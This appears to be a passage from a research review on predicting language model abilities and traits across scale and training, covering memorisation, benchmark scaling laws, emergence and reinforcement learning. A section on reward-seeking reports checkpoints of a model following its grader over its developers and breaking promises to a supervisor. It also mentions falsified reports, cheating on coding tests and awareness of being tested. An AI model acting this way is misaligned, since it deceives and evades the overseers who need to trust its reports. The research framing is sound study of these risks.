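Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, studied an easier case, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small private dataset. They measured how well the original model predicted each passage and how much its loss fell after one training step on that passage. They then fitted a classifier to the results of one completed fine-tuning run and applied it to new data.

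For a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the classifier ranked a memorised passage above an unmemorised one at least 90% of the time on all six datasets. The 1% of passages it ranked as riskiest included 95% of those the model went on to memorise in general web text, but only 7% in chatbot conversations. A classifier fitted at one model size also worked at others, so some of what makes a passage easy to memorise does not depend on size. But the method needs the model that the developer will fine-tune, so it cannot forecast what a larger model will memorise during its original training.

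### From compute to test scores

Test scores pose a similar problem, because a small model may make progress on a question long before it answers correctly. Researchers usually solve this by first predicting the loss on the correct answers from the model's size and training data, then predicting the score from that loss.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. For each test, they fitted two formulas:

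task loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (task loss − L₀)))

The first has the same form as the Chinchilla formula. The second is an S-shaped curve that starts near the score for guessing, b, rises most steeply where the task loss equals L₀, and levels off at a + b. The researchers used the formulas to predict the scores of two much larger models. These were the results for the larger one, which has 13 billion parameters:

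| Test | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa (social reasoning) | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 52.7 | 63.8 |

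The average error for the 13-billion-parameter model was 4.2 points. That model took about 200 times as much compute as the largest small model, and all the small models together took 1.3% as much compute as it did. On ARC-Challenge, the errors of the two steps added up. The first formula predicted too high a loss, and the second would have predicted an accuracy about 3.5 points too low even from the true loss.

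Two choices by Bhagia and colleagues made the task easier. They left out two tests on which the small models did not improve steadily. They also scored each model by which written-out answer it gave the highest probability, rather than by which letter from A to D it chose, because models cannot reliably choose letters until they have several billion parameters. The small models' results could not show when a larger model would acquire that skill.

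Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the two-step method compounds errors unnecessarily. They predict accuracy directly from training compute C, after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

In this formula, accuracy rises to its square root each time compute grows by a certain factor, so 25% becomes 50%, then 71%, then 84%. Across 12 tests, the average error was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. But these forecasts reached only up to 6.7 times beyond the compute of the runs used for fitting, so the smaller error does not show that the method is better at forecasting much larger runs. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because those results were too noisy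 to help.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formulas with a neural network and reports an average error of 1.99% on 66 tests, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. The network also uses the earlier scores of the model it is forecasting, so its forecasts do not come from weaker models alone.

### Why questions of mixed difficulty cause errors

Two models can have the same average loss on a test but very different scores. Suppose a test has two questions, and a model's chance of answering each correctly equals the probability it assigns to the right answer. If the first model's losses are 0.1 and 3.0 nats, those probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, and its expected score is 48%. If the second model's loss is 1.55 nats on both questions, its average loss is the same but its expected score is only 21%.

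Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, dealt with this by grouping questions of similar difficulty. They used eight small models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters to forecast a 70-billion-parameter model that took about 27 times as much compute as the largest of them:

1. Have each small model attempt every question many times, for instance 100, and record how often it succeeds.
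2. Group the questions whose success rates change in a similar way as the models grow.
3. Discard groups with no usable trend, and extrapolate each of the others separately.
4. Estimate the score on the whole test from the predicted score on the remaining questions.

The average error on eight tests was 1.63 points in the detailed results (1.36 in the paper's abstract), and the largest error was 2.38. Extrapolating whole-test scores directly gave an average error of 3.10 points, and predicting them from training loss gave 5.29.

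However, the fourth step relied on another strong model, whose results showed how scores on the predictable questions relate to scores on the whole test. Without it, the average error was 3.96 points and the largest was 8.80. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, only about half of the questions belonged to groups with a usable trend, so the small models alone gave no direct forecast for the rest.

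Xu and colleagues also found that smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones with the same training loss. This conflicts with the assumption in Lourie and colleagues' *Small-Scale Experiments* that models trained on the same data with equal losses have the same abilities. The assumption may be good enough for choosing between designs, but it is risky when a forecast has to be accurate to within a few points.

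### Forecasting from simpler tests

Compute is a poor basis for comparing models from different developers, because some developers use it more efficiently. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead used scores on simple, standard tests. Across 77 models and eight tests, three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, roughly a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80%.

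They then fitted an S-shaped curve to weaker models' results, predicting the score on a harder task from these three numbers, and applied it to stronger models. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was about 6 points on two language tasks that earlier researchers had described as unpredictable, and 10 to 11 points on two arithmetic tasks. When they used training compute instead of the three numbers, typical errors on the four tasks ranged from 11 to 35 points. They also published forecasts for future models, which held up well for models released over the following months, including one with 405 billion parameters.

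The same method used weaker models' results to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. The typical error was about 1.5 points on one collection of agent tasks and 6 on another.

These forecasts predict a harder ability from easier ones, so results from weak models alone are not enough, and a developer also needs the strong model's own scores on the simple tests. The forecasts are useful when the harder test is expensive or dangerous to run, but they cannot help a developer decide whether to train the model.

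### How often scores scale smoothly

The smooth curves in these studies come partly from the choice of tests. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

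A task can also look predictable in one study and unpredictable in another. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in a second, which used more answer options and different models. BoolQ scores showed a trend in the first set but not in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it.

Comparing only a few models makes progress look even less predictable. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 blog post, checked whether large gains on a task from a small to a medium-sized model were followed by large gains from the medium-sized model to a large one. The correlation was close to zero across several model families.

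Commenters blamed noise for the near-zero correlation, since some tasks had only about 100 questions. The author replied that noise alone should make the correlation negative. If the medium-sized model scores 3 points too high by chance, the first improvement looks 3 points larger and the second 3 points smaller. One commenter answered that some real predictability must then be cancelling the effect of noise. Later studies support that answer, because researchers obtained useful forecasts once they used many models and finer measures than accuracy.

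### Three explanations for sudden gains

Researchers call an ability "emergent" if small models show no sign of it and larger ones suddenly have it. If such jumps are real, we cannot predict them by extrapolating from small models.

Sceptics, notably Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, argued in 2023 that most jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and each token has the same chance of being right:

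| Chance that each token is correct | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Accuracy on single tokens improves steadily, while the score for complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Measuring the probability of each token would reveal the early progress. Ruan and colleagues add that many apparent jumps come from testing too few models, because a steep but smooth curve looks like a step when only five models are spread over a wide range of compute.

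Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, propose that many jumps come from random variation between seeds. They trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

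Suppose 10% of runs learn a skill at one model size, 30% at the next, then 60% and 90%. The average score rises fairly smoothly. But a researcher who trains one model per size has about a 70% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes beyond it, which looks like a sudden gain. In other cases, a smaller model could succeed and a larger one fail.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in language models. Repeating full training many times would have taken too much compute, so they reset the last layers of existing Qwen2.5 models to random values and trained the models further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. Among 80 versions of the 500-million-parameter model, one group scored near zero and another scored at or above chance. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored in the higher range. The groups remained distinct when the team measured loss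 instead of accuracy, so the scoring method cannot fully explain the split. But the low group failed mainly because it did not answer in the required format, so the split does not show that academic knowledge appears suddenly. Resetting a few layers is also only a rough substitute for training with a new seed.

The PolyPythias models provide evidence that something changes abruptly inside the network. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave all 50 models short prompts, such as a repeated string of numbers to complete. Some of the smallest models never learned to complete the string, while all the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did. The models that learned did so at very different times, and larger ones learned earlier on average.

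In the run that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints. At the same point, several attention heads began to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. The researchers copied the attention patterns of the 16 most important heads into the checkpoint from just before the jump, leaving everything else unchanged. This restored most of the ability, which is good evidence that the lack of these patterns had limited the model. However, each test used a single prompt, and the results may not apply to broader abilities.

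These findings are compatible with the smooth rise in probability that the Marin team saw in the Delphi models. A test score averages over many questions, and if a model learns to answer each one suddenly but at a different time, the average rises smoothly. Better scoring can therefore make results on a whole test predictable without giving early warning about a particular question.

A small network may also be unable to learn something that a larger one can. In the addition experiments, models with a single layer never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide they were, so training more of them would not have revealed that deeper models could. A developer can estimate a small chance of success by training many small models, but not if the chance at that size is zero.

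### When larger models get worse

Scores on some tasks fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. On other tasks, scores fall and then recover, which is called U-shaped scaling. One explanation is that these tasks contain an easier, misleading task that models learn to solve first.

*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) includes an MMLU question about which way heat "doesn't flow". On average, small models assigned a probability of 0.29 to an answer that would be right without the word "doesn't", and only 0.18 to the correct one. Random guessing would give each of the four answers 0.25. A model that has learned some physics but doesn't account for the negation therefore does worse than guessing, and a model that also accounts for the negation does better than either.

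Wu and Lo found that questions on which larger models do worse can hide progress on the rest of a test. They sorted the questions of six tests by difficulty and compared 56 language models, using the probability each gave to the right answer. As models got larger, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell, and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled at first, so the overall score stayed flat. It climbed sharply once performance on the easy questions began to rise again.

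They used this pattern to forecast the climb. Using only models from before the jump, they fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, then averaged the two. On three tests, this predicted the later scores better than a single S-shaped curve did. The test was not fully independent, though, because they located the jump by looking at the results and chose each curve's form to suit the pattern they had already found.

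The sorting may have created part of the contrast. Wu and Lo called a question hard if models below the jump did badly on it, so questions on which those models became confidently wrong ended up in the hard group. Small models may also have got some "easy" questions right by luck. One was about what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models gave the correct first option, 90%, a probability of 0.44, and gave each later option a lower probability than the one before. A habit of choosing the first option or the highest number would explain this as well as knowledge of history would.

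### Do a weak model's abilities persist?

Much of this evidence fits the rule that a strong model can usually do what a weak one can, but the weak model's failures are little help in predicting what the strong one can do. The largest Pythia model had memorised about 96% of the passages that the smallest one had, and larger models completed repeated strings more reliably. The benchmark forecasts made little use of failures. Krajewski and colleagues dropped runs that scored close to chance, and Xu and colleagues dropped groups of questions on which the small models showed no progress.

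The rule applies to abilities, but a model can also answer correctly by luck. Suppose a weak model knows the answers to 20 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will get about 40 right, half of them by luck. A strong model that knows the same 20 answers, and is right about 60% of the others, will answer only about 32 of those 40 correctly. It seems to have lost a fifth of what the weak model could do, but the questions it missed are ones the weak model guessed. Repeated attempts, or the probabilities the model gives to each option, can help separate knowledge from luck.

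Inverse scaling, where larger models score worse, is the hardest test of the rule that strong models keep the skills of weak ones. The negation questions do not contradict the rule, because the weakest models were guessing and had no ability to lose. A decline from well above guessing would be an exception, and the dip on easy questions may include some declines of this kind. Xia and colleagues found a clearer exception in odd but grammatical sentences, which small models predicted better than large ones did. The large models had lost a tendency that makes predictions of ordinary text worse. Skills are therefore most likely to persist if they continue to reduce the loss, and less likely if they are shortcuts that better skills replace.

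A small model may also have a skill that a particular larger one lacks, if learning the skill depends on the random seed used in training. Zhao and colleagues found a counting task on which average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because larger models were less likely to learn the skill, even though those that did learn it were more accurate.

### Forecasting dangerous capabilities

The rule makes a weak model's success at a dangerous task much more informative than its failure. If a small model can reliably find and exploit a certain kind of software flaw, its developer should expect a larger model trained the same way to do so too. If the small model fails, the developer learns little about whether the larger one can.

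Even the small model's limits are hard to establish. If it fails at a task 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would fail every time in about 5% of such tests. At that rate, an attacker who could recognise a success and keep trying would need only about 23 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

Developers can get some warning of a new ability by tracking the probability of each correct step instead of complete solutions, testing the component skills separately, and training several small models with different seeds to see whether any succeeds. These methods work best for abilities that develop gradually or appear in a few small models. They would miss an ability that requires a larger network or depends on an internal change that has not yet occurred in any small model.

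Accurate benchmark forecasts do not fill this gap. If a forecast is off by 2 points on a test of 1,000 questions, the strong model answers 20 more or 20 fewer questions correctly than expected, and the forecast does not identify which ones. A developer who wants to rule out a particular dangerous ability has to test the strong model itself, starting with checkpoints saved during training. The memorisation results suggest testing often, because after 58% of its training the 12-billion-parameter model had yet to memorise more than a quarter of what it eventually memorised.

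## Whether the pattern survives reinforcement learning

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models that have only been through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. Developers now usually train a model further by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a program called a grader scores the results. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3.

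### Learning from the model's own outputs

In pretraining, the next token in a document stays the same whatever the model predicts, so all runs learn from the same text. In RL, the model writes the text it learns from. One common method has the model answer each prompt several times and compares each answer's score with the average for that prompt. Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a maths problem are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so training makes each correct answer more probable with a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one less probable with a weight of 0.25. The updated model then answers new prompts and trains on those answers.

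If all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. An approach that the model uses 1% of the time has a 15% chance of appearing among 16 answers, compared with 81% for one that it uses 10% of the time. This can widen the gap between weak and strong models, because a strong model that occasionally solves a problem can learn to solve it reliably, while a weak model that never solves it makes no progress.

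RL also lacks the single target that makes accurate text predictors agree. A grader that runs a program and checks its output gives full marks to any program that works, so two models can score perfectly and still differ in anything the grader ignores, such as style or tone.

### The case for divergence

A standard example from probability theory shows how early chance results can have lasting effects. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Once the urn holds 100 balls, 70 of them red, the final share will probably be within about 5 percentage points of 70%. So an urn's early contents can be used to predict its own final share well, but they don't help predict the final share in a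 second urn.

RL training is less extreme than the urn. It would work like the urn if it reinforced every habit that happened to accompany a correct answer, but subtracting the average score cancels much of this effect when rival habits succeed equally often. A habit that earns more reward than its rivals still grows faster if it is already common, which Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls a "rich-get-richer" effect.

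*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a formula for the effect in a simplified model, where each answer follows one of a fixed set of strategies. If π is the probability that the model uses a valid strategy on a training prompt, then:

growth of π ∝ [π(1 − π)]² × (ρ − β × change in log-odds since the start)

The log-odds are ln(π/(1 − π)), ρ is the reward for valid strategies, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. At first, π grows about 80 times as fast from 10% as from 1%. Growth stops when:

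final log-odds = starting log-odds + ρ/β

If ρ/β is 4, training multiplies the odds by about 55. A starting probability of 1% becomes 36%, and one of 2% becomes 53%, so a difference of one percentage point grows to 17. But anyone who knew the starting probability could calculate the result, so RL can magnify small differences and still be predictable, at least in a model like this one, which leaves out the randomness in which answers a run samples.

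According to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, an OpenAI developer known on X as Roon said that a model's personality can shift with every training run, even if the dataset stays the same. Roon blamed random elements of training such as RL, and added that OpenAI tries to limit the drift. This is weak evidence, since it is one employee's remark with no measurements. It also does not show how much of the variation comes from RL, because pretraining runs with different seeds already differ.

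### Extrapolating the scores of a run

Average scores are more regular. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps, they had it answer 1,000 problems from outside the training set, 16 times each. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers:

score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

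C is the RL compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The team left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) out of the fit because the early scores made it less stable.

In most of their tests, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict scores over the next 8,000. In the longest run, they used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict the score at 100,000. They also fitted a curve to 16,000 GPU-hours of training on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and extended it to 45,000. In each case, the later scores closely followed the prediction. Their preferred method had a ceiling of about 0.61, with a margin of error of 0.02 estimated from three repeats.

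Developers can also use the fitted curves to predict that a method with better early results will fall behind. In an invented example, two methods both start at a score of 25% with B = 2. The fast one has a ceiling of 52% and reaches half of its gain at 2,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 61% and takes 4,000 GPU-hours to reach half of its gain.

| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
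|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 39% | 32% |
| 4,000 | 47% | 43% |
| 8,000 | 50% | 54% |
| 16,000 | 52% | 59% |

Khatri and colleagues found cases of this. Larger batches and a longer answer limit (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) each slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling.

These forecasts extrapolate much less than the Delphi forecast, which covered a 300-fold increase in compute. The longest RL forecast covered a doubling, and the one for Scout a factor of 2.8. Scores near a ceiling change little over such a range. In the table, the slow method gains only 5 points between 8,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours, so even a forecast of no change would be fairly close. The forecasting method also requires stable training, and some designs the team tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. The curves track scores on held-out problems similar to those in the training set. In runs with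 small batches, these scores kept rising while scores on outside tests stopped improving.

The larger limitation is that each curve describes only one model, so it predicts the later part of that model's run from the earlier part, not a strong model's performance from a weak one's. Scout surpassed the smaller model with a sixth of its RL compute and had a much higher ceiling, which the smaller model's curve could not have predicted. Khatri and colleagues leave for future work the scaling laws that would connect RL to model size and pretraining compute.

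Changes in a model's parameters also seem regular within a training run. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single direction of change in each parameter matrix accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and that the model moved along it at a nearly constant rate. Extrapolating along this direction from an early stage of training made training up to 2.5 times as fast, which means running only about 40% of it, while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. The version published in 2026 extended the tests from 8 models to 13.

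*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also predicts how training on one prompt affects another. In its simplified model, the change in log-odds on the second prompt is a fixed multiple of the change on the first. If the multiple is 0.5 and training raises the log-odds on the first prompt by 4, they rise by 2 on the second, enough to raise the probability of a valid strategy from 10% to 45%. A developer would still have to estimate the multiple for each pair of prompts.

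### Do later checkpoints follow the grader more?

RL is designed to raise scores, so a predictable rise in scores does not imply that traits the grader never measures will also change predictably. One such trait is reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader's preferences. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader's preferences match the developer's wishes, a model that follows one acts the same as a model that follows the other.

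In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagree. The documents state, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that the leadership prefers single ones. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model follows the grader more than the leadership. They measured this difference in log-odds.

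The team applied this to four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an imaginary European law. Across 14 coding tests, the average tendency to follow the grader rose from the early to the late checkpoint in all three comparisons. Conflicts that did not involve the grader showed little change, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The rise was clear on some tests but small or uncertain on others.

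A second experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it could complete the task only by breaking the promise. These were the rates of broken promises:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar pattern.

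The proposed mechanism is that working out what the grader wants earns reward in almost any task, so RL keeps reinforcing it. If so, a small tendency to follow the grader early in a run predicts a larger one later. The early checkpoint did show a difference of 16 points, too large to be chance with about 300 attempts per condition. But the eventual size of the difference could not be predicted from that result, and the team measured the trend afterwards instead of forecasting it. All four checkpoints also came from one run, so another seed might have followed a different path.

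The effect may not appear in every model. The blogger vigji tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Olmo may have had too little RL, or the wrong kind, for the trait to develop. A researcher who used Olmo as a stand-in for o3 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about o3.

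### Why varied training might favour general strategies

To predict which traits will grow, researchers need to know what makes them grow. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the pressures making a trait more or less common during RL. Task variety may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, which reasons from a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

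A simplified calculation shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts out 100 times as common there as a general strategy that works everywhere. Each training update multiplies the weight of any strategy that earns reward by 1.01. After 1,000 updates in a single environment, both have grown equally, and the trick is still 100 times as common. If the developer spreads the 1,000 updates evenly over ten such environments, the general strategy earns reward in every update and grows about 21,000-fold, while each environment's trick earns reward in only 100 updates and grows 2.7-fold. The general strategy ends up about 77 times as common as each trick.

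This calculation leaves out the head start that common strategies get, which would help the tricks. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first, but the rarer it is, the more variety is needed.

If van der Weij and colleagues' framework is right, a developer could measure how common a trait is in an early checkpoint and how much reward it brings, then predict whether further training will spread it. This would work for a trait that already appears in some of the model's answers, but would be less useful for a strategy the model has not yet tried. The reward a trait brings could also change as the model learns other skills. The team tested the framework on several RL pipelines, but applying it to a much larger successor also requires assuming that the successor starts with similar traits and faces similar pressures.

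### From one model to its successor

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase in future models as developers use more RL and models learn more about how developers train and test them. They infer this from a trend within one training run. They also cite signs of the same trend in another developer's model, which make the inference more plausible. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders, detected from its internal activity, grew during training. Neither result compares a small model with a larger successor.

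The size of an effect can differ greatly between models even when its direction is the same. Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of coding style, the preference for the grader was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

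RL on desirable traits also generalises unevenly across models. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to repeat an OpenAI result in which RL on traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour on many other tests. They succeeded with gpt-oss-20b but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

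Some traits carry over from one generation of models to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models mentioned goblins more and more often over several generations. While training a "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors about creatures. Ordinary tests did not reveal the habit. OpenAI could have foreseen the trend from an early model, but only if someone had thought to measure how often it mentioned goblins.

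A trait can also change direction between stages of training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model wrote that it might be in a test. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. It rose substantially when the model learned to imitate example answers, fell sharply when it trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again during RL. A forecast based on the imitation stage would have been too high for the next stage, and a forecast based on that next stage would have been too low for the finished model. The rate kept rising with further RL. OLMo 3.1, which used the same data as OLMo 3 and differed only in about three more weeks of RL, mentioned being in a test roughly twice as often.

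## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Most of this evidence comes from models that differ in several ways at once, so more than one explanation usually fits each result. Five experiments that control these differences could separate the explanations. Researchers could run all five with public models and a modest amount of new training.

### What Pythia cannot show as it stands

The Pythia models are the obvious starting point because their training text, code and checkpoints are public. However, models of every size were trained on the same text in the same order, which may make their predictions similar. Biderman and colleagues found that order matters little for memorisation, since the 12-billion-parameter model memorised passages at about the same rate from every part of its training. Their result does not cover ordinary predictions.

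Researchers could use existing runs to test whether training on text in the same order makes models' predictions more alike. At 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, the original run read its text in the same order as the 12-billion-parameter model, but the nine PolyPythias repeats did not. If order matters, the large model's predictions should be closer to the original run's than to any repeat's. By chance, the original would be the closest of the ten runs one time in ten, or one time in eight at 410 million parameters, after excluding two abnormal repeats. It would be the closest at all three sizes about once in 800 times.

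Pythia has repeated seeds only for models up to 410 million parameters, so we can't use it to measure how much its larger models vary from seed to seed. Biderman and colleagues decided against repeating the whole suite because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million.

Pythia is also unsuitable for testing scaling collapse, because its number of training tokens per parameter varies with model size. New runs could test it by training models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. This would take about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations in total, half as many as one 160-million-parameter Pythia run.

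Smaller flaws also affect comparisons between sizes. The 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers, while the 410-million-parameter model has 24. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) leaves the 1-billion-parameter model out of all its comparisons between sizes. According to *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an independent guide to the suite, the two largest models set their starting parameters differently from the others. The guide also reports that, until February 2026, the public files for the original 14- and 31-million-parameter runs contained models trained on deduplicated text. Earlier comparisons between those runs and the repeats therefore varied the data as well as the seed.

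### A fault in the released runs

An ordinary PolyPythias seed changes both the starting weights and the data order. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* lists six additional runs meant to separate the two. Three "data-seed" runs change only the data order, and three "weight-seed" runs are supposed to change only the starting weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that the released weight-seed runs had not used different seeds for their starting weights. These runs should therefore be near-copies of the original 160-million-parameter run, differing only through small numerical errors. Tang and colleagues trained two replacements with new starting weights and repeated the original run on the same system for a fair comparison.

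The fault casts doubt on at least one published result. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these separated runs to study how much each kind of text contributes to learning. It found somewhat more variation between runs with different data orders than between runs with supposedly different starting weights. We would expect this if the starting weights were the same.

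The faulty runs are still useful because they show how far two runs diverge when they differ only by numerical error. Any effect of the seed has to be larger than that.

### Newer open models

Several newer families fill some of Pythia's gaps:

| Models | What they add | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Three seeds at each of 11 sizes, up to 9.7 billion parameters | Larger models also read more text |
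| DataDecide | 25 datasets at 14 sizes, up to 1 billion parameters | One basic architecture |
| Michaelov and colleagues' models | Three architectures, six matched seeds, 73 checkpoints per run | One dataset and only 2 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, with some checkpoints before step 1,000 | Different text, tokens and design from Pythia |
| Olmo 3 | A newer 7-billion-parameter model with checkpoints from several stages of training | No checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000 |
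| Amber and Crystal | Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on very different mixtures of text | One size |

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) compared public model families for a study of early training and found that most save checkpoints too late or too rarely. TinyLlama's first checkpoint after the start comes at 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3 has one only every 94 billion. In Pythia, runs with different seeds have already diverged after about 4 billion tokens.

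### Experiment 1: different sizes at equal loss

The first experiment compares a fully trained small model with a partly trained large model that has the same loss. If all models learn the same things in the same order, these two should differ no more than two small models trained with different random seeds.

The small models would be the 410-million-parameter PolyPythias runs, excluding the abnormal seeds 3 and 4. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3 in their study of divergence, which may have made runs of this size look less alike than they normally are. The large model would be the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. By the Chinchilla formula, it should match the small models' final loss at around step 7,300, 5% of the way through training. It would match a 70-million-parameter model at around step 1,100, when the large model is changing quickly and the nearest checkpoints are at steps 1,000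 and 2,000.

The experiment measures the KL divergence between the large and small models' predictions on new text, averaged over both directions, and divides it by the average divergence between small models trained from different seeds. If two small models differ by 0.10 nats and the large model differs from each by 0.11, the ratio is 1.1, and size has hardly any effect beyond the usual random variation. A divergence of 0.30 nats would give a ratio of 3, which would mean that models of different sizes reach the same loss by learning substantially different things.

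The learning rate could distort this comparison. It is near its maximum at step 7,300 but falls to a tenth of that by the end of a run, so the large model's parameters would be noisier. Researchers could lower the learning rate on a copy of the large model, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did, then match the losses again. Biderman and colleagues have already resumed training from saved checkpoints, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text.

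If networks share an order of learning, the ratio should be close to 1. If small networks approximate a shared limit, or have rougher versions of the same representations, the ratio should start above 1 and fall as the small model gets larger. The shared-data view makes no firm prediction, because a 410-million-parameter model is still far from the loss floor. If shared ingredients are the explanation, the ratio should also be low within Pythia, but much higher between Pythia and OLMo 2.

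Even if the ratio is 1, two models may behave differently after further training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. The final losses were within 5% of one another. They then trained every model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, with each group of cities drawn from a single region. On groups that mixed regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

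Copying a successful model's next-token predictions into two of the poor models did not help, but copying its internal representations raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. The equal-loss experiment should therefore have a second stage in which researchers fine-tune the matched models on the same new task and compare them again.

### Experiment 2: starting weights and data order

To separate a seed's effect on starting weights from its effect on data order, researchers could train nine 160-million-parameter models, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and three data orders. Some pairs of runs would differ only in weights, some only in order, and the rest in both. The released near-copies of the original run provide the baseline.

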